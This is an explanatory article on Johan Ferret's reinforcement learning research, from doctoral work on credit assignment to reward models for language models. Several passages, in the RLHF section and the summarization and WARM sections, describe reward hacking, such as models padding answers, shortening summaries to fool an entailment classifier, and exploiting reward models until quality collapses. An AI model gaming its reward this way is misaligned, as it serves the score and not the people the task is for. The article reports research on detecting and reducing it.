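# Johan Ferret: from a reinforcement learning doctorate at Inria Lille to language model training at Google DeepMind

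## Education, doctorate and the technical background

Johan Ferret is a French research scientist at Google DeepMind who works on reinforcement learning (RL) and its use in training large language models. RL trains a program by trial and error to choose the actions that collect the most reward over time. During a doctorate at Google and a public laboratory in Lille, Ferret studied which actions in a long sequence bring about the result. Since then, most of Ferret's papers have dealt with language models and the problems caused by training them on a reward signal that is only roughly right.

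Ferret's personal page lists an engineering degree in computer science and applied mathematics from Télécom Paris and a master's degree in machine learning from École Polytechnique. Ferret then worked for two years as a research engineer at DreamQuark, a French company that made machine learning software for banks and insurers, before starting the doctorate.

### A doctorate between Google Brain and Inria Lille

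Ferret worked with the Google Brain team in Paris and belonged to an Inria team in Lille. Google Brain was Google's deep learning research group until it merged with DeepMind in 2023, and Inria is France's national research institute for computer science. The Lille team changed its name from SequeL to Scool during the doctorate, on 1 November 2020 according to Preux, who heads it. CRIStAL, the Lille laboratory that runs the team jointly with Inria, describes SequeL's subject as sequential decision making under uncertainty, or how an agent with a goal can learn the best behaviour in an unknown environment.

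Most of the daily work seems to have happened on the Google side. In the acknowledgements of the thesis, *On Actions that Matter*, Ferret (2022) mentions "visits to the lab" in Lille and regrets not spending more time with the team there. Hussenot, another doctoral student with the same two affiliations, calls the arrangement a CIFRE doctorate, after the French scheme in which a company employs a doctoral student and a public laboratory co-supervises the work. Ferret's page lists both affiliations but does not use that term. Ferret also thanks two fellow students, Nino and Léonard, and hopes to finally write a paper with them someday. Nino Vieillard and Léonard Hussenot co-authored several of the later language model papers.

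Ferret had two supervisors, Philippe Preux from SequeL and Olivier Pietquin from Google. Preux, a professor of computer science at the Université de Lille, had led SequeL since April 2006, according to Preux's *other research activities*, and stayed on as head of Scool. Ferret credits Preux with noticing the email to the team that led to the doctorate. According to *Olivier Pietquin*, the Earth Species Project's profile of its present chief scientist, Pietquin worked in France as a professor, specialising in machine learning and signal processing, and went to DeepMind in 2016. Pietquin then moved to Google Brain as its first hire in France and led research in reinforcement learning and speech processing there.

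Ferret calls Matthieu Geist, also at Google, a "third, non-official PhD advisor", and the thesis's statements of authorship support this description. Geist co-wrote five of the six articles that came out of the doctorate, and proposed the research direction for one, proposed the theoretical analysis for another, and checked the proofs for two more.

Ferret defended the thesis, *On Actions that Matter: Credit Assignment and Interpretability in Reinforcement Learning*, on 4 July 2022 at Villeneuve d'Ascq, outside Lille. David Filliat of ENSTA Paris chaired the committee and refereed the thesis with Fabien Moutarde of Mines de Paris. Ofra Amir of the Technion and Théophane Weber of DeepMind sat as examiners alongside the two supervisors. The examiners' work matched both subjects in the title, as Amir had worked on summarising an agent's behaviour for human observers and Weber had helped develop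 one of the credit assignment methods that the thesis compares. The title page lists Geist as an invited member of the jury, while the university's record, *De l'importance des actions* (2022), lists Geist as an ordinary member.

### A key, a door and fifty steps

The thesis rests on a few standard definitions. An agent observes the *state* of its environment, chooses an *action*, and receives a number, the *reward*, along with the next state. Then the cycle repeats. The agent's *policy*, written π, is the rule by which it chooses its next action, usually a probability for each action in each state. The quantity to maximise is the *discounted return*, a sum of rewards in which later ones count for less:

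G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here r₀ and r₁ are the rewards at steps 0 and 1, and the discount factor γ is at least 0 and less than 1. The *value function* V(s) is the agent's average return from state s onwards if it follows its policy. The action-value Q(s, a) is its average return if it first takes action a in state s and then follows its policy. The *advantage* of that action is the difference Q(s, a) − V(s).

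Suppose an agent starts next to a key. At step 0 it either takes the key or walks past it. It then walks down a corridor for 49 steps, and at step 50 it tries a locked door. If it has the key, the door opens and it collects a reward of 1; otherwise it gets nothing. This is a simplified version of a test task that Ferret uses to introduce the subject. If γ is 0.98, taking the key yields a return of 0.98⁵⁰, or about 0.36, and walking past yields 0. An agent that takes the key half the time has a value of about 0.18 at the start, so the advantage of taking the key is about 0.36 − 0.18, or 0.18.

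Anyone who knows the rules can see that the choice at step 0 determines the outcome. The agent has only a record of 51 actions with a reward at the end, and it must work out how much each action contributed to that reward. This problem is called *temporal* credit assignment. Ferret distinguishes it from *structural* credit assignment, which arises throughout machine learning and involves deciding which of a model's internal parameters to adjust.

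The first difficulty is delay. Most RL algorithms use some form of temporal-difference learning, which corrects the estimate for each state using the estimate for the next one. Suppose all the estimates start at zero. The first time the agent opens the door, only the estimate for step 50 changes. The change reaches step 49 on the second success, step 48 on the third, and the choice at step 0 on the 51st. Until then the agent has no reason to prefer the key, so if it picks the key up half the time, it needs about a hundred trips to learn that the key is worth picking up. This corridor is an easy case, because the agent cannot wander off. In general, Ferret warns, delays can slow learning exponentially.

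One of the known remedies, TD(λ), spreads each correction over all the recently visited states at once, with a weight that shrinks by a factor of γλ for each step back in time. This helps, but it assigns credit by closeness in time. With λ at 0.9, the starting state receives about 0.2 per cent of the correction that the state in front of the door receives, although the outcome was decided at the start. Ferret thinks such modifications are generally not enough.

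The agent could instead wait until the end of each trip and average the whole returns, which connects the key to the door in a single trip. But suppose each of the 49 corridor steps also gives a reward of +1 or −1 with equal probability. These rewards average out to zero and have nothing to do with the key, yet they give the return a standard deviation of about 4.6, while the gap between taking the key and leaving it is 0.36. Many trips without the key will therefore look like successes, and the agent would need roughly 1,260 trips of each kind before the gap in the averages was twice its standard error.

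Ferret adds that the problem is harder when the agent sees only part of the state, and so has to remember whether it holds the key, or when the environment changes over time.

Someone who already knows the solution can reward the agent for picking up the key, which removes the delay and makes the task simple. *Explicit* credit assignment methods try to get the same effect from data by estimating how much an action influenced an outcome and reinforcing the action accordingly. A value function does this only implicitly, because it combines the effect of one action with the effects of everything the agent does afterwards. Ferret concedes that implicit credit has been enough for some very hard problems, citing among others the program that reached grandmaster level at the video game StarCraft II. The main argument for explicit methods is therefore efficiency, and it is strongest in tasks like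 this one, where a few decisions determine the result.

### Importance as the common thread

Knowing that step 0 matters is useful to the agent, and it is just as useful to a person trying to understand the agent. A complex task can involve thousands of decisions, and an observer who wants to know why an agent succeeded or failed should start with the few that counted. From this overlap comes the central claim of the thesis. Credit assignment and explainability look like separate open problems, Ferret argues, but both have partial solutions that amount to estimating how important an action is. (By explainability Ferret means, roughly, how well a human can understand or predict what a model does, and the thesis treats "interpretability" as a synonym.)

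The importance of an action depends on a purpose. An action can be important for scoring well, for reaching a particular state, for explaining why one policy does better than another, or for keeping open the possibility of going back, and the doctoral papers estimate several of these kinds of importance with different algorithms. In the conclusion of the thesis, Ferret acknowledges that importance must always be measured against a goal, and leaves a single method covering a whole family of goals to future work. The claim is therefore best read as a shared way of looking at two problems, with some shared tools, rather than a unified theory. On credit assignment, Ferret wrote that the field "desperately" needed to formalise the problem better, and called for a benchmark with standard tasks and an agreed way of scoring the credit that a method assigns.

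### Rewards learned from human preferences

In the closing pages of his thesis, Ferret discusses language models as a possible tool for explaining what RL agents do. His next papers treat the language models themselves as agents. The definitions carry over directly: the state is the prompt plus the text written so far, the action is the next token (a word or a piece of one), and the policy is the language model. The reward has to be constructed, because a summary or an answer has no built-in score. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) derives it from comparisons. People read two responses to the same prompt and mark the one they prefer. A second network, the *reward model*, then learns to give each response y to a prompt x a numerical score r(x, y), on the assumption that the probability of a person preferring y₁ to y₂ is σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). A lead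 of 2 points, for example, corresponds to an 88 per cent chance of being preferred. Training adjusts the scores to make the choices people actually made as probable as possible. The score usually arrives only when the response is complete, so with language models, too, there can be a long delay between the decisive word and the reward.

In the last stage, RL changes the language model so that its responses score higher, while a *KL penalty* discourages it from moving away from a reference model π_ref, usually the model as it was before this stage. The objective is to maximise the average of r(x, y) − β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) over the model's own responses. The average of the logarithm is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another, and β sets its weight. At the exact optimum, a response's probability is proportional to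 its probability under the reference model multiplied by exp(r/β). If one response scores 2 points more than another, the ratio of its probability to the other's is therefore about 7 times what it was under the reference model when β is 1, and about 55 times when β is 0.5. The penalty is necessary because the reward model only approximates human judgement from a limited set of comparisons, and hard optimisation tends to exploit its errors. If annotators mostly chose the longer of two answers, length alone may raise the score, and the language model learns to pad. This is *reward hacking*, which means raising the score without improving, or while worsening, what the score was meant to measure. It predates language models, and Ferret mentions agents that reached superhuman scores in Atari games by exploiting bugs, and agents in physical simulators that threw a hammer at a button they were supposed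 to hit with it. A KL penalty limits how far a model can go in that direction, but it doesn't correct the faulty scores, and a high enough β also stops the model from learning what the reward model got right.

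## Doctoral papers on which actions matter, 2019 to 2022

Ferret's first doctoral paper addressed the problem of the key and the door by training a separate network to identify which earlier actions led to a reward. *Self-Attentional Credit Assignment for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* appeared in an early version at a workshop in 2019 and in full at the IJCAI conference in 2020. Ferret, Marinier and colleagues call the method SECRET. They designed it for transfer, which means using what an agent learned in one task to speed up learning in another. The right sequence of movements changes from one maze to the next, but keys still open doors, so the method transfers the credit given to actions while the agent learns its behaviour afresh in each maze.

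### Credit from a network that predicts rewards

The network is a small Transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, with a single attention layer. It processes the observations and actions of a saved trip in order and predicts at each step whether the reward is positive, negative or zero. Each prediction combines information from the current and earlier steps, using *attention weights* that add up to 1. If predicting the reward at the door depends on the moment when the agent took the key, that moment should get a large weight, and SECRET treats this weight as credit.

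A network given the whole state does not need information from earlier steps, because the current state already shows whether the agent is holding the key. Ferret and colleagues therefore hid part of the state. In their mazes, they gave the network only the three-by-three square around the agent.

SECRET then turns the credit into extra rewards. It gives each state a *potential* φ, which is the credit that the action leading into it received for later rewards, averaged over saved trips. Moving from state s to state s′ earns an additional γφ(s′) − φ(s). If the state just after taking the key has a potential of 0.9, every other state has 0, and γ is 0.98, taking the key earns a bonus of about 0.88. Moving on then brings a penalty of 0.9 one step later, which discounting reduces to about 0.88, so the two cancel. Because of this cancellation, the technique, known as reward shaping, leaves the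 best policy unchanged. The bonus draws the agent to the key early in training, but picking up a key does not by itself increase the agent's total discounted reward.

To test whether the network credited the right steps, Ferret designed a grid game named Triggers, in which the agent must activate every switch before collecting prizes. A prize is worth +1 if all the switches are on and −1 otherwise, so the experimenter knows which earlier steps made a reward possible. After training on 40,000 episodes played by a random policy, on average 96 per cent of the steps to which the network gave attention weights above 0.2 had activated a switch, and these steps included 94 per cent of all switch activations.

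The second test used DMLab, a set of 3D environments that the agent sees in first person. In the task, coloured keys open matching doors. Random play almost never succeeds, so the network learned from 10,000 runs by an agent that could already do the task. The network's attention was again concentrated around the moments when the agent picked up a key.

In both settings, agents learned faster with the shaped reward on new mazes of the same kind. The credit also carried over from 8×8 to 12×12 Triggers grids, and to grids with inverted controls, where "up" moved the agent down. There, starting from the weights of an agent trained with normal controls could slow learning, while SECRET's shaping only helped.

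The DMLab result is weaker evidence than it looks, because Ferret and colleagues computed the potentials from a state they built by hand out of the agent's position and the key it was holding. This builds in the knowledge that keys are worth tracking, and they acknowledge that it limits the method's generality. SECRET also has to collect some trips in each new environment before it can help. *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024), which uses attention to spread a language model's reward over its response, describes the need to train a separate predictive model as a drawback of SECRET and most similar methods.

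According to the thesis's authorship statements, Pietquin proposed the direction for SECRET. Ferret ran the first experiments, suggested using a Transformer instead of an older type of sequence network, and did the Triggers work. Raphaël Marinier did the DMLab experiments, and Ferret and Pietquin wrote most of the text.

### Learning from unexpected success

SECRET needs saved trips that include some successes. Successes are rare in hard games, so an agent has to learn as much as it can from each one. Self-imitation learning, which other researchers introduced in 2018, does this by reinforcing actions that turned out better than the agent expected. The original version needed an explicit policy to adjust. *Self-Imitation Advantage Learning* (Ferret, Pietquin and Geist, 2020) adapted it to algorithms without one, such as DQN, which trains a network to estimate the value of each action and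 mostly picks the action with the highest estimate.

DQN learns from a store of past experience, and the returns in that store go stale. Early trips may have taken the key and then missed the door, so the store pairs taking the key with a return of 0 long after the agent has learned to finish the job. The method, SAIL, replaces the reward r with

r + α(max(G, Q(s, a)) − maxₐ′ Q(s, a′))

where G is the return the agent actually got after taking action a in state s, the last term is the value of the best action available, and α is 0.9 in all the experiments. Suppose the agent values its best option at 0.1 and a stored trip shows that taking the key returned 0.36. The bonus is 0.9 × (0.36 − 0.1), or about 0.23. Later the agent correctly values taking the key at 0.36, and it revisits an old trip with a return of 0. Using G alone would give a penalty of 0.32, but the first maximum replaces the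 stale 0 with 0.36 and the penalty disappears.

If the stored return never exceeds the current estimate, the formula reduces to Advantage Learning, an older method that widens the gap in value between the best action and the others. Comparing SAIL with Advantage Learning therefore isolates what self-imitation adds. Ferret and colleagues ran the comparison on 59 Atari games, including 16 in which simple exploration rarely finds high scores. These are the final scores on six of the 16, with all three methods built on DQN:

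| Game | DQN | Advantage Learning | SAIL |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Frostbite | 392 | 2,833 | 7,912 |
| Private Eye | −114 | 153 | 10,068 |
| Venture | 35 | 371 | 989 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Q*bert | 10,178 | 13,426 | 9,310 |
| Solaris | 1,437 | 2,216 | 855 |

SAIL had the highest score in 10 of the 16 games. Across all 59 games, its average improvement over Advantage Learning was 101.4 per cent, but the median was only 6.7 per cent, so a few games like Private Eye account for most of the average. The full comparison used only three training runs per game.

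Adding SAIL to IQN, a stronger variant of DQN that estimates the whole distribution of returns, raised its score on Montezuma's Revenge from 0 to 833. Adding RND, a popular exploration bonus, instead raised it to 161. Combining SAIL, RND and rewards summed over three steps raised it to 5,180. SAIL slowed IQN from about 100 frames per second to 95, while RND slowed it to 45.

An agent that imitates its best results may be imitating results it got by luck. The standard Atari test repeats the agent's previous action a quarter of the time, whatever the agent chooses. When Ferret and colleagues turned this off, SAIL's average advantage over Advantage Learning more than doubled. Raising the repeat rate lowered SAIL's scores, but more randomness makes the games harder for any agent, and the experiment doesn't show how much of the drop came from imitating luck. Geist had proposed the research direction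 and the first steps. Ferret ran the experiments, wrote most of the paper and released the code.

*Adversarially Guided Actor-Critic* (2021) encourages exploration by training a second network to predict the agent's choices and giving the agent a bonus for departing from those predictions. Ferret and Yannis Flet-Berliac contributed equally to the paper. Flet-Berliac proposed the direction and ran the final experiments, while Ferret reimplemented the method, simplified it by removing a Transformer and found better settings.

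### Actions that an agent can't undo

More exploration also gives an agent more chances to make a mistake it cannot undo. *Self-Supervised Reversibility-Aware Reinforcement Learning*, a Google Research blog post about Ferret's next paper, gives the example of robots, which are costly and can break. The paper, *There Is No Turning Back* (2021), presents a way for an agent to learn from experience which actions it can reverse. Ferret and Nathan Grinsztajn contributed equally to it.

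The method trains a classifier to predict which of two states from the same run came first. Anyone can tell that a picture of a whole egg came before one of the same egg broken, but nobody can tell the order of two pictures of a person at either end of a room. The classifier receives each pair in shuffled order, and no one has to label the data because the run itself records which state came first.

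Suppose an action takes the agent from s to s′. The estimated reversibility is the classifier's probability that s comes *after* s′. It is close to 0 if the agent never returns to s, and around one half if it moves freely between the two. Grinsztajn proved that, for an ideal classifier, the estimate is at least half the probability that the agent's policy returns to s. An estimate of 0.05 therefore means that the policy returns at most 10 per cent of the time.

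That guarantee concerns what the policy does, which may differ from what is possible. If undoing an action takes five exact moves, a random policy choosing among four actions will make those moves in a row about once in a thousand attempts, so the classifier may treat the action as irreversible.

The paper uses the estimate in two ways. *Reversibility-aware exploration* subtracts a penalty from the reward when a step looks irreversible, so the agent learns to avoid such steps but can still take them. *Reversibility-aware control* blocks any action whose estimated reversibility falls below a threshold and makes the agent choose again.

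The penalty suits Sokoban, a puzzle game about pushing boxes onto targets. The player can't pull a box, so one push into the wrong corner can make a level impossible, and an agent early in training spends much of its exploration in positions that are already lost. With the penalty added, IMPALA, a standard agent, consistently solved every level in a set of 1,000. An outright ban on irreversible pushes would work badly because some levels require a final push into a corner.

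Cartpole+ tests the ban on moves that look irreversible in a task where the agent keeps a pole upright by moving a cart left or right, for up to 50,000 steps instead of the usual 200. The classifier learned only from random play, in which the pole falls after about 20 steps. A policy that moved at random, but with those moves blocked, kept the pole up for the full 50,000 steps. DQN reached at most 1,152 steps under a standard training procedure, and a more recent variant reached 2,801. Cartpole+ is close to an ideal case for the method, because letting the pole fall is both the irreversible event and the only way to fail.

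Turf is a small grid world in which the agent earns a reward for reaching a goal. It can follow a stone path or cross grass, which its steps permanently damage. The reward gives an ordinary agent no reason to avoid the grass. With the penalty, the agent learned to keep to the path, though it could still damage grass while learning. Blocking prevented all damage during training, but the agent took longer to learn to reach the goal. The threshold controls this trade-off between safety and performance, because a stricter one also blocks harmless moves that the agent may need.

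Researchers who study robots and other agents that must learn without a person resetting the scene have taken up the idea. *When to Ask for Help* (2022) describes a method, PAINT, that trains its own reversibility classifier to check whether the agent is stuck. *REVERSAL-BENCH* (2026), a benchmark for this kind of learning, cites the 2021 paper. *Learning to Undo* (2025) criticises two of that paper's design choices. The classifier compares states only within a fixed stretch of time, so it misses longer ways back, and a single threshold applies to every situation and needs retuning for each environment. The first objection applies to the five-move example above, and the second matters most for the blocking method, where a badly chosen threshold can stop the agent from doing its job.

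Ferret proposed this line of research, designed the method and the Sokoban tests, and ran the early experiments. Grinsztajn worked out the formal theory and ran the Cartpole and Turf experiments. The two shared the writing equally.

### Paying to take control

A reversible action can still decide the outcome. If an agent needs a key to open a door and walks past it, the agent can turn back at any time, but it will fail at the door if it doesn't. In *Lazy-MDPs*, Jacq, Ferret and colleagues (2022) measure this kind of importance by how much the agent gains from choosing for itself.

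An MDP, or Markov decision process, is the standard mathematical description of an RL task. A lazy-MDP adds one action, the *lazy action*, which leaves the decision to a fixed default policy. Every other action costs a penalty η. The agent should take control only where doing so gains more than η, and the paper calls this gain the *lazy-gap*:

G(s) = maxₐ Q(s, a) − the average of Q(s, a) under the default policy

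Here Q includes any penalties the agent will incur later. Suppose the default policy takes the key half the time. At step 0 the gap is the advantage of taking the key, 0.18. In the corridor it is 0, because there is nothing to decide. If η is 0.1, the agent incurs the penalty once, to take the key, and lets the default policy act for the rest of the trip. If η is above 0.18, the agent never takes control. Jacq and colleagues proved that, in general, the highest useful penalty is the largest lazy-gap under the default policy.

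In their first test, an agent had to cross three rivers by slippery bridges, with a reward of 1 for arriving and −100 for falling in. The default policy was perfect on land and random on the bridges, and the best policy took control only on the bridges. In a game with a key, a door and a treasure, and a random default policy, raising η confined the agent's control to the passages between rooms and the squares around the treasure. Two older measures of importance were less selective. The gap between the best and second-best actions highlighted every state on the best route, and the gap between the best and worst actions mostly tracked closeness to the reward.

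In Atari games with a random default policy, the agent took control just before the ball reached the paddle in Breakout, and while aiming in Bowling, when it could still affect the throw. Jacq and colleagues judged these examples by looking at selected frames and did not test whether the method helps people predict an agent's behaviour. They also say that the method shows where a decision matters but not why.

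Agents could often give up most of their control with little loss of score. On Gravitar, the lazy agent got almost the full score of a standard DQN agent while choosing fewer than 10 per cent of its actions, and on Zaxxon it got 80 per cent of the score with under 30 per cent of the control. The Gravitar result is less impressive because DQN plays that game poorly. It scored 299 in the SAIL experiments, against 1,292 for SAIL. On Frostbite, where DQN is also weak, a low penalty doubled the score, probably because random default moves made the agent explore more.

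A smaller experiment supports that explanation and shows that the result is sensitive to the penalty, η. Jacq and colleagues placed an apple worth 0.1 near the start of the treasure game. Ordinary agents mostly settled for the apple. With η at 0.03, the agent kept exploring and learned to reach the treasure, but at 0.05 it never took control.

The default policy can also be a half-trained agent, and the learner then takes over where that agent is weak. On 60 Atari games, this gave steadier progress than continuing to train the half-trained agent, but the final scores beat those of DQN trained from scratch only when the researchers picked the best penalty for each game afterwards. Ferret proposed the direction, designed the method and the final Atari experiments, and shared the writing equally with Alexis Jacq, who developed the theory and ran the smaller tests.

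### What the doctorate left open

Three of the four methods need a person to supply something: a hand-built state for SECRET in DMLab, a threshold for reversibility and a penalty for lazy-MDPs. A bad choice can undo the benefit, as the apple experiment showed. Jacq and colleagues left finding a way to choose the penalty automatically to future work. Ferret and Marinier's paper left open how to use SECRET while an agent is still learning, instead of on trips saved beforehand.

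The papers also give no way to compare their answers. Taking the key scores highly under SECRET and has a large lazy-gap, but it may be reversible if the agent can put the key down again. Ferret left a single method for many goals to future work, but his thesis goes some way towards a common standard for credit assignment. It sets out criteria for a sound measure of credit and describes an ideal reference that simulates what would have happened if the agent had acted differently. This requires a simulator that can replay the same situation with another action, which an agent learning from experience usually lacks. Ferret returned to the problem of defining and testing credit in a survey published in 2024.

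## The turn to language models and reward models, 2022 to mid-2024

By the time *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) appeared in the journal Transactions on Machine Learning Research in 2024, most of Ferret's work was about language models. The entry *Johan Ferret* in dblp, a computer science bibliography, lists Ferret second of the survey's six authors, after Eduardo Pignatelli and before Matthieu Geist.

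Ferret's own page lists a research scientist job at Google DeepMind directly after the doctorate, without a start date. A paper from June 2023 lists Ferret's affiliation as Google Research, and one from January 2024 lists it as Google DeepMind. The change probably reflects Google Brain's merger with DeepMind, announced in April 2023, rather than a move to a new employer. Google Brain was part of Google Research, and Google already owned DeepMind. The job most likely began between July 2022, when Ferret defended the thesis, and June 2023.

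### Rewarding summaries that stick to the source

Language models that summarise articles often add plausible details that the article doesn't contain. Roit, Ferret and colleagues (2023), in *Factually Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Textual Entailment Feedback*, used RL to discourage this, with a reward that doesn't require human ratings. A separate classifier estimates the probability that the article *entails* the summary, meaning roughly that anyone who accepts the article must also accept the summary. The reward is the logarithm of that probability, so a probability of 0.9 gives a reward of about −0.1 and a probability of 0.1 gives about −2.3. A KL penalty keeps the model close to its starting version, which had learned to summarise from examples.

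Because the score covers the whole summary, the RL algorithm has to infer which word caused a low score. Other methods can trace an error to particular words, but Roit and colleagues note that they may be much slower to compute.

The main dataset, XSum, contains about 200,000 BBC articles and uses each article's opening sentence as its reference summary. These sentences often include facts that the rest of the article doesn't repeat, so a model that imitates them learns to invent details. Earlier researchers had found that the articles entail only about 20 per cent of these summaries.

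Human raters judged summaries of 100 test articles, with three raters for each summary. The table compares their judgments with automatic measures on the test set. The two RL models differ in the strength of the KL penalty and in how randomly they choose words. ROUGE-1 measures how many single words a summary shares with the reference.

| Measure | Trained on examples only | RL, stronger penalty | RL, weaker penalty |
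|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Raters: supported by the article | 27.3% | 39.0% | 56.6% |
| Raters: covers what matters | 61.6% | 70.6% | 78.0% |
| Raters: concise | 35.0% | 45.3% | 61.0% |
| Classifier: entailed by the article | 63.9% | 83.2% | 94.7% |
| ROUGE-1 | 45.3 | 44.8 | 41.8 |
| Average length in tokens | 21.7 | 20.1 | 17.7 |

People rated the RL summaries better on all three counts. The lower ROUGE score is weak evidence against them, because the raters judged only 23.6 per cent of the reference summaries to be supported by their articles. The gap between the classifier and the raters is more serious, because the reward can't correct errors that the classifier doesn't detect. The classifier accepted 94.7 per cent of the summaries from the model with the weaker penalty, while people accepted 56.6 per cent. Of 39 summaries from this model that the raters rejected, 28 contained a small invention,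 such as a name, a number or a job title, and the classifier passed most of them.

Some of the improvement also came from leaving out or generalizing details. Roit and colleagues examined 60 cases in which the classifier's label for a summary changed during training. In 27 of them the model had dropped a detail, and in 13 it had used a broader phrase, such as saying that astronauts had "returned to Earth" instead of "landed in Florida". A model with 220 million parameters left out far more and hacked the reward with summaries half as long as the references. The average length changed only slightly for models with 770 million and 11 billion parameters. The paper lists Ferret second of 19 authors and credits Roit, Ferret and Lior Shani with equal contributions.

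### Replacing the human annotators

An entailment classifier measures only one quality of a text. The reward models used in RLHF can cover anything that people prefer, but collecting the preferences is slow and expensive. In 2022 researchers at Anthropic trained a reward model on a mixture of human and AI judgements, an approach that became known as reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), but they did not compare the two kinds of judgement directly. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale et al., 2023) made that comparison. Ferret is fifth of its eleven authors.

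They used PaLM 2 L, a large Google model of the time, as the labeller. It received a prompt and two responses, and in the best set-up for summaries it wrote out its reasoning before choosing. The label was the pair of probabilities the model gave the two responses, so it could be 60 to 40 instead of 100 to 0. Language models tend to favour a response because of its position, so the researchers presented every pair in both orders and averaged the results. They then trained a reward model on these labels and used it to train PaLM 2 XS, a much smaller model.

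Human evaluators rated models trained on AI feedback about as highly as those trained on human feedback for summaries and helpful conversation. They preferred the AI-feedback model's summaries to the starting model's 71 per cent of the time, compared with 73 per cent for the human-feedback model. For helpful conversation, the figures were 63 and 64 per cent. When evaluators compared the two trained models directly, they preferred the AI-feedback model 50 per cent of the time on summaries and 52 per cent on conversation, neither significantly different from a tie. In a third test, they rated 88 per cent of the AI-feedback model's responses as harmless, against 76 per cent for the human-feedback model and 64 per cent for the starting model. Lee and colleagues estimated that AI labels cost less than a tenth as much as human ones.

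The labeller's choices between summaries matched human choices 78 per cent of the time, about as often as human annotators agree with each other (73 to 77 per cent). With PaLM 2 XS as the labeller, agreement fell to 62.7 per cent, but a model of the same size trained on these labels beat the version it started from in 68 per cent of comparisons.

A variant, *direct-RLAIF*, drops the reward model. During RL, the labeller gives a probability to each score from 1 to 10 for every new response, and the probability-weighted average is rescaled to become the reward. When both methods used the same small labeller, people preferred the direct-RLAIF summaries to those from ordinary RLAIF 60 per cent of the time. One likely reason is that a reward model learns from the starting model's responses and becomes less accurate as the policy changes, while the labeller can rate the policy's current responses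 directly.

These are averages, so two sources of feedback can score the same while making different mistakes. Lee and colleagues warn that training may amplify the labeller's biases, and recommend human experts for fields such as medicine and law. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) describes human feedback as often noisy but with little bias, and AI feedback as having little noise but a lot of bias. Collecting more labels averages out noise but not bias. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a review from a statistical perspective, accepts that AI feedback can match human feedback at lower cost, but warns that a biased judge can distort the objective.

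### Averaging the parameters of reward models

Reward models have two problems, whoever supplies the labels. A reward model learns from a fixed set of responses, but the policy changes during RL and starts to produce text unlike any of them. The labels are also inconsistent. The people who labelled responses for InstructGPT, an OpenAI model from 2022, agreed only 72.6 per cent of the time. *WARM* (Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues, 2024) addressed both problems by training several reward models on the same comparisons and averaging their parameters, or weights. If a parameter is 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 in three models, it is 0.5 in the merged model.

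With networks trained from scratch, this usually fails. Two networks can do the same job with their internal units in a different order, so the same parameter may play one role in the first network and another in the second, and the average is useless for both. Reward models fine-tuned from one pretrained model have a common starting point and don't move far from it, so their parameters remain compatible. Researchers call the resulting property *linear mode connectivity*. For two reward models with parameters φ₁ and φ₂, and any λ between 0 and 1, it means that

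accuracy of (1 − λ)φ₁ + λφ₂ ≥ (1 − λ) × accuracy of φ₁ + λ × accuracy of φ₂

Ramé and colleagues checked this on reward models because no theorem guarantees it. The models must also differ, since averaging identical copies gains nothing. The researchers therefore varied the training settings and the order of the data, and started some runs from different checkpoints of the same earlier training stage.

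The older alternative is an *ensemble*, which runs all the reward models and averages their scores. An ensemble of six models needs six times the memory and computation of a single model to score each response during RL, whereas the merged model needs no more than a single model. When the models' parameters are close together, the two methods give nearly the same scores. They differ mainly in how they treat patterns that only some of the models have learned.

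Suppose all the reward models have learned to check whether a summary covers the main point, and one in five has also learned a quirk of the training data. In an ensemble, the quirk has a fifth of the effect it would have if every model had learned it. In a simplified network with two layers, a pattern affects the score only if the first layer detects it and the second gives it weight. Averaging the models' parameters shrinks both the detection and the weight to a fifth, so the quirk's effect falls to 1/25. In general, if a share p of the models has learned a pattern, its effect is multiplied by p in an ensemble and by p² after weight averaging. The derivation assumes unrelated patterns and a very large number of models, so it explains the tendency but doesn't predict its size in a real network.

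To test this, Ramé and colleagues flipped a quarter of the training labels. A model can fit a flipped label only by memorising it, and the merged model reproduced fewer of them than the ensemble did. It was also slightly less accurate than the ensemble on the correct training labels, but more accurate on summaries from other language models. This last gain was small. In their main example, the two single reward models, the ensemble and the merged model were all within about one percentage point of each other in accuracy.

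The effect on RL was much larger. The task was to summarise Reddit posts, and PaLM-L, a large model, generated the preference labels using RLAIF. To detect reward hacking, the researchers also scored the summaries with a bigger reward model not used in training. Its scores rose at first, then collapsed as the policy learned to exploit the training reward. Averaging more reward models delayed the collapse. Going from six to ten delayed it further but didn't raise the peak, perhaps because the four additional models were the least accurate.

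The best policy, trained with six averaged reward models, won 79.4 per cent of comparisons with a policy trained on the best single reward model. It also beat the model from before RL 99.8 per cent of the time. According to Ramé's undated *WARM* slides, a policy trained with ordinary RL beat that earlier model 98.5 per cent of the time.

PaLM-L labelled the training data and also judged the comparisons behind all these win rates, so the 79.4 per cent reflects PaLM-L's preferences. Human evaluators might have favoured the policy by more or by less. WARM beat an ensemble when each used two reward models, but the researchers didn't run larger ensembles because of the computing resources required, so it is unclear how WARM with six models compares with an ensemble of six.

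Ferret is the last of the paper's seven authors. Ramé, then a student researcher at Google DeepMind, names in the slides Ferret and Nino Vieillard as supervisors, which is better evidence of Ferret's role than the author order.

### Errors that every reward model shares

Averaging removes mistakes that differ between reward models, but if all the models have learned to favour long summaries, the average will too. Ramé and colleagues give this example and suggest that other methods may be needed to deal with it. Their formula implies that WARM could make the problem worse. If half the models have learned a subtle sign of quality and all have learned to reward length, the subtle sign keeps half its weight in an ensemble but only a quarter in WARM, while length keeps its full weight in both.

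The experiment with flipped labels doesn't address this objection. Flipping labels imitates careless annotators, whose errors each reward model memorises differently. But a preference for long answers pushes every model in the same direction, and so do the biases of an AI labeller. All the preference labels in the experiments came from one AI labeller.

The paper acknowledges two further advantages of ensembles. They can combine models with different architectures and pretraining, which are less likely to share errors, and disagreement between the models can indicate that a score is unreliable. But Jacob Eisenstein and colleagues had concluded in 2023 that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking".

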